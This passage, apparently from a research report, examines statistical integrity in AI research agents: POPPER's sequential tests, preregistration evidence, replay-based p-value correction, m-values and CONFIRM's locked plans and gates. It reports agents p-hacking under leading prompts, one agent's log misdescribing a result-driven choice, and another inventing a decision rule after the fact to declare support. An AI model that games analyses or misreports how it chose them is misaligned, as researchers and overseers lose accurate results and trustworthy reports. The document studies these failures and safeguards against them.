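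*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 automated research systems. Of these, 83% had publicly available code, but only 38% had publicly available random seeds or execution records, which other researchers need to reproduce a run.

### POPPER's sequential tests

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin et al., 2025) introduces POPPER, a system that automates much of this process. It takes a broad hypothesis, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", and tests it against existing datasets. One agent proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and a test for it. It can see the table and column names but not the data. A second model judges whether the test is relevant. Another agent then writes the code, runs the test and returns a p-value.

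POPPER combines the results by converting each p-value into an e-value:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

An e-value works like the return on a bet against the null hypothesis, here that the gene has no such effect. If the null hypothesis is true, a stake of one dollar is worth at most one dollar on average after each bet. POPPER bets the whole amount each time, so it multiplies the e-values. The chance that the stake ever reaches ten dollars by luck is at most 10%, so the system can stop as soon as the product reaches ten and keep its error rate at 10%, however many tests it planned. Repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value and stopping once it falls below 0.1 would push the error rate above 10%.

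With κ = 0.5, which fits Huang and colleagues' published example, the formula becomes e = 0.5/√p. The first test of the ZAP70 hypothesis gave p = 1.0 and halved the stake to 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the final stake implies that POPPER halved it again. The fourth gave p = 0.00047 and raised the stake to 30.78, enough to accept the hypothesis.

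To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their datasets so that no real relationships remained. POPPER's error rates on three benchmarks were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%, close to or below the 10% target. It detected between 58% and 64% of the true hypotheses. Without the relevance judge, the error rate rose to 34% on one benchmark. The choice of language model mattered even more, with an error rate of 78% on the same benchmark when POPPER used Claude Haiku 3.5. In a small comparison, POPPER performed about as well as nine computational biologists and worked almost ten times faster.

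The guarantee is mathematically sound, but it holds only if each test follows from the main hypothesis, each p-value is valid given what the agents already know, and the decision to stop depends only on the evidence so far. Agents may break these conditions. Among 128 failed runs, 36% involved a misinterpreted p-value and 17% a test that did not follow from the hypothesis. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes an invalid analysis in which GPT-5.4 noticed outliers in its data, fitted an ordinary linear regression anyway, and reported a false discovery.

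Shuffled columns are also an easy negative control to pass, because shuffling removes both the effect being tested and any confounding, in which a third factor produces a real but misleading association. POPPER's tests are designed to refute the null hypothesis rather than the claim itself. A leak or a biased judge could produce small p-values in test after test, and each would count as support for the claim. In the sycophancy example, POPPER would be well suited to ruling out luck but could miss the other five explanations.

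Even with a 10% error rate, fewer than 90% of accepted hypotheses may be true. Huang and colleagues point out that if every hypothesis given to POPPER is false, everything it accepts will be false too. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that search for patterns in a model's behaviour. The false discovery rate is the average share of reported discoveries that are false. The researchers tested existing methods that rely on a language model's judgement and found rates between 40% and 95%.

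Madras and colleagues reduced the false discovery rate to about the 10% target with a rule that demands stronger evidence when an agent tests more hypotheses. If the agent tests K hypotheses and wants a false discovery rate of at most α, it may report the k strongest only if the weakest of them has an e-value of at least K/(kα). For one success among 20 sycophancy variants and a 10% target, the required e-value is 200. The rule also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. Their own method, DISCO, recovers some of this loss by counting only the hypotheses it actually tested. A simpler option for the sycophancy agent is to choose one variant and test only that one on new prompts.

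### Making falsification part of the result

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose as a general standard that when an agent helps produce a claim from existing data, the report should include its best attempt to prove the claim false. Researchers used to skip such attempts because they took too much time, but an agent can both produce an analysis and try to break it with almost no effort. Journals could require a runnable version of every analysis and encourage reviewers to attack it with their own agents.

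To show why this is necessary, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second reported almost no difference (p = 0.855).

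The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the second agent's confidence interval (−0.050 to +0.060 points per 10 units) includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was too imprecise to detect the association, so it did not show that the association was absent. A check that required a narrower interval would have caught this. The example still shows that an agent can steer an analysis towards the answer it was told to find.

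Fa and Culjak warn that reanalysing old data cannot replace new experiments, and that POPPER has so far worked only with existing datasets. An agent studying small language models can run new experiments more easily than one studying public health, because it can retrain the model with shuffled labels or write new prompts within hours.

They argue for their proposal but did not test whether agents following it would publish fewer false claims. The proposal also does not specify how good an attempted refutation must be. An agent could meet the standard with a dozen attempts that had almost no chance of succeeding, unless it also had to report how often each attempt detects a planted fault.

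## Preregistration and the choice of analysis

Fa and Culjak's two agents reached opposite conclusions about vitamin D and depression because each could choose its analysis after seeing what other analyses produced. Human researchers have always had the same freedom. Over the past 25 years, many have tried to give it up by recording their planned analysis before seeing any results, and there is now some evidence about how well that works.

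### Registrations, plans and registered reports

In the simplest form of preregistration, researchers enter a study in a public registry, with a date, a hypothesis and a main outcome, before they collect the data. The entry may be only a few lines long. A stricter form, which economists call a pre-analysis plan, also specifies how the researchers will clean the data, which observations they will exclude, which statistical model they will fit and how they will handle multiple outcomes.

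For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the study begins and promises to publish the results whatever they are, provided the researchers follow the plan. This limits the researchers' freedom to change the analysis, and it also changes their incentives, because they no longer need a positive result to get published.

The level of detail in a preregistration matters because a registered hypothesis can still leave choices about the analysis open. The sycophancy agent could register the hypothesis that its best variant gives way to users less often than the untrained model. It could still decide later which model should judge the replies, whether to drop empty ones, and whether "You may be right, but most sources disagree" counts as giving way.

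### How choosing an analysis produces false positives

In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn calculated how much the freedom to choose an analysis increases the rate of false positives. They simulated thousands of experiments in which the groups did not really differ, so every significant result was false. If the analysis were fixed in advance, 5% of the experiments would produce a significant result at the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

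They then gave the imaginary researcher some ordinary choices. A researcher who measured two related outcomes and could report either of them, or their average, got a false positive 9.5% of the time. Adding ten people to each group when the first test was not significant, then testing again, gave a rate of 7.7%. The option of adjusting for gender gave 11.7%, and the option of dropping one of three experimental conditions gave 12.6%. With all four choices, the rate was 60.7%.

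To show that this could happen with real data, they ran a small experiment and reported that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger than listening to a different song did. They got this statistically significant result by measuring many things, adjusting for one of them, the age of each student's father, and not reporting the others.

A researcher can have this problem without trying several analyses. Suppose the sycophancy agent scores its data only once, finds a dozen ambiguous replies from its winning variant, and reasonably counts them as disagreement. If most of the ambiguous replies had come from the untrained model, it might just as reasonably have counted them as giving way. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. The p-value is wrong because it is calculated as if the agent would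 have used the same scoring rule whatever the data looked like.

### What happened when people registered their studies

The best-known evidence comes from heart disease. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They report that 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. The US trial registry opened in 2000, and researchers had registered all 25 later trials.

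Twelve of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on another heart-related outcome. If the researchers had not named their main outcome in advance, they could have presented one of these benefits as the finding. But other things also changed around 2000. For example, ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which made it harder for a new drug to add any benefit.

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. They found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Many of the registered reports were replications, which researchers may undertake because they doubt the original finding. But among the 30 that tested something new, only half supported the hypothesis, so replications do not explain most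 of the gap. Researchers may also choose registered reports when they are unsure of their hypothesis and want a guarantee of publication.

In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Abel Brodeur and three colleagues examined the effects of registration and detailed pre-analysis plans separately. They looked for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is significant, in 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. A common sign is a surplus of results just past the significance threshold. They report that registered studies looked much like unregistered ones, but studies with a complete pre-analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking.

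These researchers were not randomly assigned to register or write plans, so the comparisons cannot show how much of each difference the registration or plan caused. Careful economists may both write better plans and be less inclined to p-hack. Brodeur's result is still what Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn's simulations would predict, because a short registry entry leaves most of the damaging choices open.

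### Departures from the plan

A plan also has little effect if researchers ignore it and nobody checks. In *Comparing Dream to Reality*, Aline Claesen and colleagues examined 27 studies that earned a preregistration badge from *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none. The departures usually concerned sample size, exclusions and the statistical analysis, which a plan is supposed to settle.

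Many departures from a preregistered plan are harmless, and some are improvements. A researcher who finds that the planned model does not suit the data should use a better one. Leaving the change unreported is harmful because readers will then believe the result passed a planned test that was never run.

Running more analyses than planned is another common departure from preregistration. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 human teams that all tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. On average, the teams ran 1.8 times as many statistical models as their registered designs implied. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran 2.6 times as many as its own plans implied, and exceeded the planned number in all 20 of its runs. OpenAI's Codex kept to its planned number on average, although individual runs varied widely.

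Even advocates of preregistration have got this wrong. In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues, including several prominent reformers, published *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had made 16 new discoveries using large samples, preregistration and other recommended practices, then repeated one another's experiments. The researchers reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, and they credited these practices for the high rate.

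The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The team had preregistered the individual experiments but not the overall analysis behind the headline result, although they stated in the paper that they had. The project originally set out to study why effects shrink when researchers repeat an experiment. The editors were also concerned that the team had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The team agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration but disputed the other concerns.

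An automated research project could easily make the same mistake. An agent might preregister each of 50 experiments and then write a summary whose main claim appeared in none of the plans.

### Whether registration can make up for a weak theory

Aba Szollosi and colleagues make a more basic objection in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020). They argue that a good theory already implies particular predictions and constrains how to test them, so registration adds little. A weak theory is compatible with many results, and registering one of them in advance doesn't improve the theory, even if the guess turns out to be right. They also worry that researchers will treat registration as a mark of quality and put less effort into their theories.

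Lakens defends preregistration on different grounds in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science*, arguing that its purpose is to let other people judge how severe a test was, in Mayo's sense. Readers cannot judge that from a finished paper, because they do not know what the researchers would have done if the results had been different. They can learn this from a preregistered plan, which is useful even when it shows that the test was weak.

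The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims. If the sycophancy agent registers a test of its best variant on new prompts and the variant passes, that is good evidence that the variant lowers the score, even if the agent doesn't know why. The result gives much less support to the agent's explanation that the model has learned to hold firm when it is right, because a model that contradicts everybody would pass the same test. Adding prompts in which the user is right would distinguish the two models, but nobody would think to add them without considering what sycophancy is.

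### Agents asked for a compelling finding

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes two reasons an automated analyst may go wrong: it may be unable to find the truth, or it may let something other than the evidence shape its conclusions. Preregistration mainly addresses the second. Several studies from 2026 measure how often agents need it.

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Samuel Asher and colleagues ran 640 sessions in which the two agents reanalysed published political science studies that had found little or no effect. The prompts varied in how strongly they pushed for a significant result. The agents generally gave similar estimates under neutral and leading prompts, and they refused outright requests to p-hack. But when a prompt asked for the largest estimate the data could support, and described this as a responsible way to report uncertainty, both agents tried many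 analyses and reported inflated results. The inflation was greater for studies that left more room for choice than for a randomised experiment.

Later in the year, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, found that newer agents needed much less encouragement. The researchers simulated data on 2,000 people, half of them randomly assigned to an employment programme that had no effect. The data included nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress, each measured after six and twelve months. In the prompt, the researchers asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study, and encouraged the agent to explore, explain its choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding.

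Each agent analysed about 100 such datasets. The shares in which it reported a significant effect were:

| Agent's model | Significant results when no effect existed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

An agent that tested 18 independent outcomes and reported the best one would find a significant result about 60% of the time, so the two GPT models must have searched more widely than this. They could also choose subgroups, control variables and the form of the regression.

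The analyses themselves were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna's finished programs on fresh data with no effect, the programs produced significant results at about the expected 5% rate. A reviewer who read only the code would have found nothing wrong.

These percentages depend on the prompt, which asked for a finding and gave the agent no natural way to report that there wasn't one. The behaviour also varied between tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported a false positive in 74% of the simulated datasets, but showed no sign of selecting by significance in data from a famous study of minimum wages, even when the researchers disguised the data. When asked for the most statistically compelling result in that study's data, it declined to lead with it because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence".

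### Replaying the agent

Human researchers cannot forget a dataset and analyse it again, but an agent can start afresh as often as anyone likes. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how strongly an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result, and then correct the p-value. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset. It reports a p-value and the program that produced it.
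2. The researchers draw many smaller samples from the data, without replacement, and run the agent's program on each. They sort the samples into a favourable group, where the p-value is at least as small as the original, and an unfavourable group.
3. They restart the agent on samples from both groups, with the original prompt and no memory of its earlier work. Once it has finished, they ask whether it chose the same statistical model and hypothesis as before.
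4. They compare how often it did so in the two groups, and adjust the p-value.

If p is the original p-value, a₁ the share of favourable samples on which the agent chose the same analysis, and a₀ the share of unfavourable ones, then

corrected p = p·a₁ / [p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀].

This is Bayes' rule. If there is no effect, the program produces a p-value of p or less in a proportion p of datasets. The formula gives the corresponding proportion among only the datasets on which the agent would have chosen this analysis. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same.

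In one test, GPT-6-Luna worked for an imaginary think tank that wanted the most compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. It ran the same regression on six outcomes and picked the one about unemployment because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Its log described the other regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". The original p-value was 0.0123. On replay, the agent chose the same analysis for 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, so

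corrected p = 0.0123 × 0.158 / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) ≈ 0.030.

The agent had clearly selected by result, despite what it wrote in the log, but the finding remained significant.

The formula also gives the right answer for the sycophancy agent. If the agent always reports the best of 20 useless variants, and their scores are independent, the corrected p-value is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰. A score of 33% has a one-sided p-value of about 0.025, which the correction raises to 0.40, the chance that at least one of 20 useless variants would score 33% or lower.

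In the simulated employment programme, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. Gunsilius and colleagues also took data from three published experiments and replaced the real treatment with a fake or shuffled one. On these data, the correction reduced the rate from 97.1% to 5.9%.

The main assumption is that the agent's preference for an analysis that looks favourable is at least as strong in the small samples as in the full data. If it is weaker, the correction will be too small. This could easily happen when another analysis competes for the agent's attention. Suppose the full data contain a real effect on debt that is three standard errors from zero. In a sample one tenth the size, the same effect will typically be only about one standard error from zero, and the agent may not notice it. The replays would then be weak evidence of how the agent chooses when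 a strong rival is present. Running more of them would not help, because they would only measure the small-sample behaviour more precisely.

The method also requires the agent to describe its analysis truthfully and to choose the same one reasonably often when replayed. In 19 of 99 simulated cases, the agent never chose the original analysis in 640 replays, so the method could not estimate a corrected p-value.

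Fixing the analysis in advance takes fewer resources than replay and finds more real effects. When Gunsilius and colleagues set the programme's true effect on employment at 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance detected it 78.8% of the time, and the replay method confirmed the agent's finding 49.5% of the time. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99.0% and 87.9%. The comparison somewhat favours the planned test because it assumes that someone already knew to look at employment. Replay is most useful when a dataset cannot be extended and nobody knew beforehand what to test, which is seldom the case for an agent that can write new test prompts.

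### Agents that correct themselves

Agents often try to correct for this problem. On the simulated data, GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models adjusted nearly all of their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, which they typically reported as more than 300. GPT-6-Luna adjusted 58% of its significant findings.

A hurried reader would rarely see the adjusted p-values. No agent returned one as its answer, and they appeared in the opening of the written report for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the agent.

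The number of tests an agent counts is also a poor basis for a correction. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In other runs, with the treatment shuffled, it counted from 12 to 1,252. The size of the penalty therefore depended on how long the agent happened to search. The count also omits the analyses the agent would have tried if the data had looked different, which is the problem Gelman and Loken raise. Fixing a list of permitted analyses before the agent sees the data would solve both problems.

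### The same estimates with a different verdict

An agent can also change its conclusions without changing its estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the human teams' question about immigration and social policy to Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent worked on it 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a prompt with instructions to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. In every run, the agent first wrote a plan, then carried out the analysis and wrote a conclusion.

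The second prompt changed Claude Code's estimates only slightly. The share of estimates that were negative and significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which is within the range of chance. But the number of runs in which Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20. For Codex, that number rose from 3 to 5.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated which results would count as support, for example a significant negative effect on at least four of six outcomes. Under the confirmatory prompt, only eight did, and at least ten of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule ended in a finding of support.

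Their figures also imply that having a rule gave little protection once the agent knew what it was supposed to find. Since 18 runs in total ended in support, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have done so. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did.

One likely reason is that the agent wrote the rule itself, after reading the instruction. Rules that required several outcomes to agree appeared in six neutral plans but only two confirmatory ones. The agent could also ignore its rule later. Ten of the neutral conclusions quoted the rule from the plan, compared with two of the confirmatory ones. In one run, the agent announced a new rule in its conclusion and declared support because 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction, whether or not they were significant.

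Claude Code was doing what the prompt asked, so it was not being deceptive, but its conclusion would have misled someone who read nothing else. A person or agent with no stake in the answer needs to set the decision rule, and something other than the judgement of the agent doing the analysis should apply it.

A plan that fixes only what to measure is not enough either. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 automated analyses of three datasets and told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. For a study of football referees, it was the difference in the probability of a red card between players with dark and light skin. The agents could still choose how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for and which statistical method to use. Agents told to look for support for the hypothesis found it more often than agents told the hypothesis was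 implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset.

A separate model checked each analysis for serious errors. It rejected more than half of the analyses by agents told to seek support for the hypothesis, and less than a quarter of the rest. But the differences in conclusions remained among the analyses that passed. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect.

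It is also hard to list every choice in advance. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 analytic decisions Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work did not fit the categories they had prepared, and at least one such decision changed a conclusion. It is therefore safest to preregister the finished analysis program, after testing it on dummy data, because the program cannot run until every choice has been made.

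### The m-value

If nobody fixed the analysis in advance, it is still possible to ask how unusual the reported result is among all the results that reasonable analyses would have given. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, call their measure of this the m-value, short for multiverse value. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and imagines new data. An m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis:

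m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it).

Suppose there are 100 defensible ways to score the sycophancy agent's saved replies, using different judges and different rules for ambiguous answers. If only two show a drop of seven points or more, the reported drop has an m-value of 0.04. A reader would have good reason to ask how the agent chose its scoring method.

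To collect the alternative analyses, Miao and colleagues had agents study the same data from different starting points. For the question about immigration and welfare, agents received a pro-immigration, anti-immigration or neutral persona. Each agent fitted and logged about 100 statistical models. A reviewing model removed those with major errors, which left 4,392. The whole exercise cost about $100.

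The middle 95% of the agents' results ran from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above it, so the same data could support a strong negative effect or a significant positive one. Miao and colleagues placed 897 analyses by human researchers within this range. If the human analyses had been typical of the agents' analyses, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human researchers and 16.7% for the agents.

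Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. They may be right, but about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that none of the agents used, and an unusual method can give an extreme result even if nobody chose it for that reason.

An m-value also depends on who supplies the alternatives. Adding agents with more extreme personas would widen the range and make almost any claim look ordinary. Personas may be losing their effect, however. Miao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose conclusions followed its assigned persona. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with that model and got much the same result, with 13 of 18 agents opposed to immigration finding a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 in favour finding a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona.

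An agent can choose its analysis unfairly and still get an ordinary m-value. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an unremarkable m-value of 0.23 for GPT-6-Luna's think-tank finding, although the replays had shown that the agent was more than twice as likely to choose that analysis when its result was significant. Other agents had searched the same data and found similar results. The m-value compares a result with its alternatives, while the replay correction measures how the agent chose it, so a result can pass either test and fail the other.

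### What a fixed plan would prevent

Suppose the sycophancy agent commits to a complete plan before it retests its winner. It saves the trained model, the number of new prompts, the judge and its instructions, the scoring program, and the rule that it will withdraw the claim unless the winner is at least four points better. It also writes the sentence it will report in each case.

This would prevent nearly everything that inflated the results of Gunsilius and colleagues' agents. The agent could not switch to another measure, drop awkward prompts, or add prompts until the difference passed four points. The result would not need a replay correction, however widely the agent had searched beforehand. The fixed rule and wording would also stop the agent from describing a two-point drop as "clear progress", provided a program, or someone other than the agent, compared the result with the rule.

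The plan would not show that the analysis was unusual. The agent might have picked a lenient judge while developing the method, and the plan would then preserve that choice. Calculating an m-value from other judges and scoring rules would help. A proposal by Thomas (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, would also help. Under this proposal, researchers who use a language model as an instrument preregister their study for the next model to be released, because they cannot have tuned their prompts to it.

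A plan also wouldn't correct a mistake in it. Strand preregistered her analysis of listening effort, and her clock still started too early. A plan can't make an agent forget the answer it expects, either. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten tasks in which missing data or code made it impossible to reproduce a published result. With only the study's files, Claude Code recognised this every time. When it could also read the published paper, its accuracy fell to 63.3%, apparently because it tended to copy the number from the paper. Hiding the expected result from the agent that runs the check would be a better safeguard than any plan.

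Agents also create a problem that is rare among people, because they can write plans with almost no effort. If the sycophancy agent wrote a separate plan for each of 20 useless variants, and each had a 3% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass about 46% of the time. The agent could then report that variant with a genuine preregistration. Readers therefore need to see every plan the agent filed and what happened to each one. They also need to know that the agent wrote each plan before running the test, since an agent that can run the test privately first can make any result look like a prediction.

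## Locking an agent's plan before the results

When human researchers file a plan with a registry, readers have to trust that the researchers had not already seen the results. An agent requires less trust because its harness controls which files the agent can read, which programs it can run and in what order. The harness can withhold the test data until the agent has committed to a plan.

### How a plan becomes binding

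A program must be able to check the plan, so the plan needs a criterion such as "the winner disputes true beliefs less than three points more often than the untrained model" rather than "the model should stay helpful," which leaves room for argument. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) starts from a format for research records in which every claim has fields for its scope and for what would disprove it. A person can use these fields, but a program cannot determine from them whether the evidence passes, so a tool called ARATest adds a check that a program can run. It keeps the original claim beside the check so that a reviewer can see whether the two match.

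The harness then calculates a cryptographic hash, a short string that depends on every character of the plan. If the agent later changes "four points" to "three points", the plan no longer matches the hash. A service outside the agent's control has to record the time, because the hash doesn't show when the agent wrote the plan. The service also has to publish the total number of plans the agent filed, because the hash doesn't show whether there were others.

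Next, code that the agent cannot edit runs the test, applies the decision rule and logs every attempt, including those that crash. The rule should cover every outcome. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026), which concerns agents that maintain computer clusters, gives a simple example. Before running anything, the researchers decided to continue if two of three results were significant, release a limited version if the results were mixed, and change direction if there was no effect.

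Finally, the report has to include the checks that failed. *RIDAR* (2026), which describes a system for detecting integrity problems in agents' research, has a criterion that unfavourable results, including those from unfinished runs, must appear both in the report and in its conclusions, such as the abstract or headline. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) used programs to enforce similar rules on its own research. A check would fail if the final list of limitations left out a threat to the results that the team had listed before collecting the data. The team had also written down in advance what it would conclude from null and adverse results, and it ended up reporting two such conclusions that it "would have preferred not to fire".

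### CONFIRM's plan and gates

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, combine most of these steps in a system for agents that analyse brain scans. An agent turns a question into a plan with six parts:

C = (θ, D₁, D₂, Z, M₀, G)

For example, the agent might ask whether the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease. θ is the effect to estimate and its expected direction. Here the effect is the difference in hippocampal volume between people with dementia and healthy people. D₁ is the group of participants in which the agent looks for the effect, and D₂ is a separate group for replication. Z lists the variables to adjust for, such as age, sex and scanner. M₀ is the number of tests the agent declares, and G contains the thresholds for passing.

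The system hashes and locks the plan before it reads any outcome data. Ordinary code then does the analysis and applies five gates. The language model receives the results only to describe them in words, and a program discards any number in its draft that differs from the record. The gates resemble checks the sycophancy agent might need:

| Gate | A claim passes if | Similar check on sycophancy |
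|---|---|---|
| Search history | The effect remains significant after correction for every test tried | Count all 20 variants |
| Measured confounds | The analysis adjusts for any recorded difference in site, scanner, field strength or software between the groups | Give both models the same standing instruction |
| Power | The sample would detect a modest effect at least 80% of the time | Use enough prompts |
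| Stability | At least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses agree | Try other judges and scoring rules |
| Replication | The effect appears again in every replication group | Use new prompts |

For the search-history gate, the system does not rely on the agent's own count of its tests. It uses

M = max(M₀, tests in the agent's log, measures actually analysed).

For a claim about a single measure, the p-value must then be at most 0.05/M. If the sycophancy agent declared one test but its log contained 20, the limit would be 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Its best score has a p-value of about 0.025, so the claim would fail.

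Researchers choose one of three standards before they see the results. Screen requires only the search-history and confound gates, Replicate also requires the replication gate, and Full requires all five gates.

An agent whose claim fails may propose revised analyses, but the original claim stays withheld. A program rejects any revision that changes the basic question, the expected direction, the datasets or the thresholds, or that drops a variable from the adjustments. Each revision that runs raises M, and the system rechecks the successful ones against the final value of M. Their support still counts as exploratory until they pass on data the agent did not use in its search.

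One claim was that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. CONFIRM withheld it because the scans had been processed with four different versions of the software, and the version was associated with age. The agent proposed three revisions. The program rejected one because it restricted the sample to people aged 65 or over, which was not a permitted subgroup. The other two adjusted for the software version, passed every gate and passed again on the unused data.

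The agent started from 215 withheld claims and found 70 revisions that passed on the search data, but only 17% of those tested on unused data passed there. When the agent was told that a claim had failed but not why, the rate was 7%. Some revisions may have failed because the unused samples were small. The final test was still clearly necessary, even though the system had already corrected for the number of attempts.

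### What CONFIRM's error rates measure

Wei and colleagues tested CONFIRM on claims with plans fixed in advance. Some had support in the published literature and some did not. Another 150 were controls, each with a deliberate flaw. The table shows the share of each kind that different methods accepted:

| Method | Flawed controls (150) | Supported by the literature (31) | Not supported (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
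| Fixed rule adapted from another system | 38% | 65% | 40% |
| Panel of three model critics | 23% | 48% | 13% |
| Single model as judge | 29% | 55% | 20% |
| p < 0.05 in every group | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Screen standard | 3% | 61% | 40% |
| CONFIRM, Replicate standard | 1% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Full standard | 0% | 48% | 13% |

CONFIRM accepted at most 3% of the flawed controls, while the other methods accepted 23% to 38%. It recovered at most 61% of the supported claims. Both maximums come from Screen, its loosest standard, which also accepted six of the 15 unsupported claims. Full accepted two of the 15. Simply requiring p < 0.05 in every group also accepted two, and it recovered one more supported claim than Full. On a larger set that included patterns across the whole brain, Full accepted two of 19 unsupported claims and the single judge accepted four. These samples are too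 small to show that Full is better at judging real claims.

Full's clear advantage is on the controls, many of which violate the requirements that the gates test. Wei and colleagues made 42 of them by drawing the two groups unevenly from different scanning sites and leaving the site out of the analysis. The confound gate rejects any plan that leaves out a recorded site difference, so it was almost certain to reject all 42. The other methods accepted between 79% and 100% of them, which accounts for most of their errors. Removing the confound gate from Full would have raised its error rate on the controls by 24 points, compared with at most two points for any other gate.

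The low error rate therefore shows that the gates work as intended on the flaws they were written for, but it gives little idea of how many other flaws would get through. For example, the confound gate checks only four variables, so it would miss it if patients moved more in the scanner than healthy volunteers. An agent could get an equally low error rate for its sycophancy checks by testing them only on empty replies and leaked prompts.

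The controls reveal a weakness in the model judges, which accepted the claims even though they had received the figures showing that site differed between the groups. A fixed rule is more reliable here because it uses the same evidence every time.

Wei and colleagues also had CONFIRM write and run 289 plans of its own, then retested most of the claims on new data. Of the claims Full had confirmed, 63% replicated, compared with 15% of those it had withheld. This is better evidence than the controls because nobody had built the flaws to match the gates.

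The gates also rejected many claims that may be true. Full withheld 59% of all 51 literature-supported claims. Of the withheld claims, 87% failed to replicate in the second group of participants, so the published findings may be wrong, or the effects may have been too small to detect in that group.

### Frozen papers in the August study

Chen and colleagues already lock part of each agent's plan. Before training, each agent writes a paper that covers the motivation, earlier research, training objective, data and settings, and in which it declares that its method complies with the rules. The harness freezes the paper under a permanent identifier and posts it unchanged with the score, so the agent cannot change its rationale to fit the result. The monitor's approval applies only to the code it read. If the agent edits the code, it must get approval again, and the evaluator scores only approved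 methods.

These papers set the method in advance, but not a measurable prediction or when the agent would admit failure. In the paper on sycophancy, for example, the agent did not give a number for the improvement it expected or name a result that would prove its explanation wrong.

The agents could not choose measures that made their results look better, because the researchers had fixed the benchmarks and the limits on damage to general abilities. But freezing the papers could not stop an agent from re-running the same model to try for a higher score by chance, because the description of the method would still be accurate. The harness could easily freeze a few more fields, including a numerical prediction, a list of failure modes and a decision rule.

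### A template and a public register

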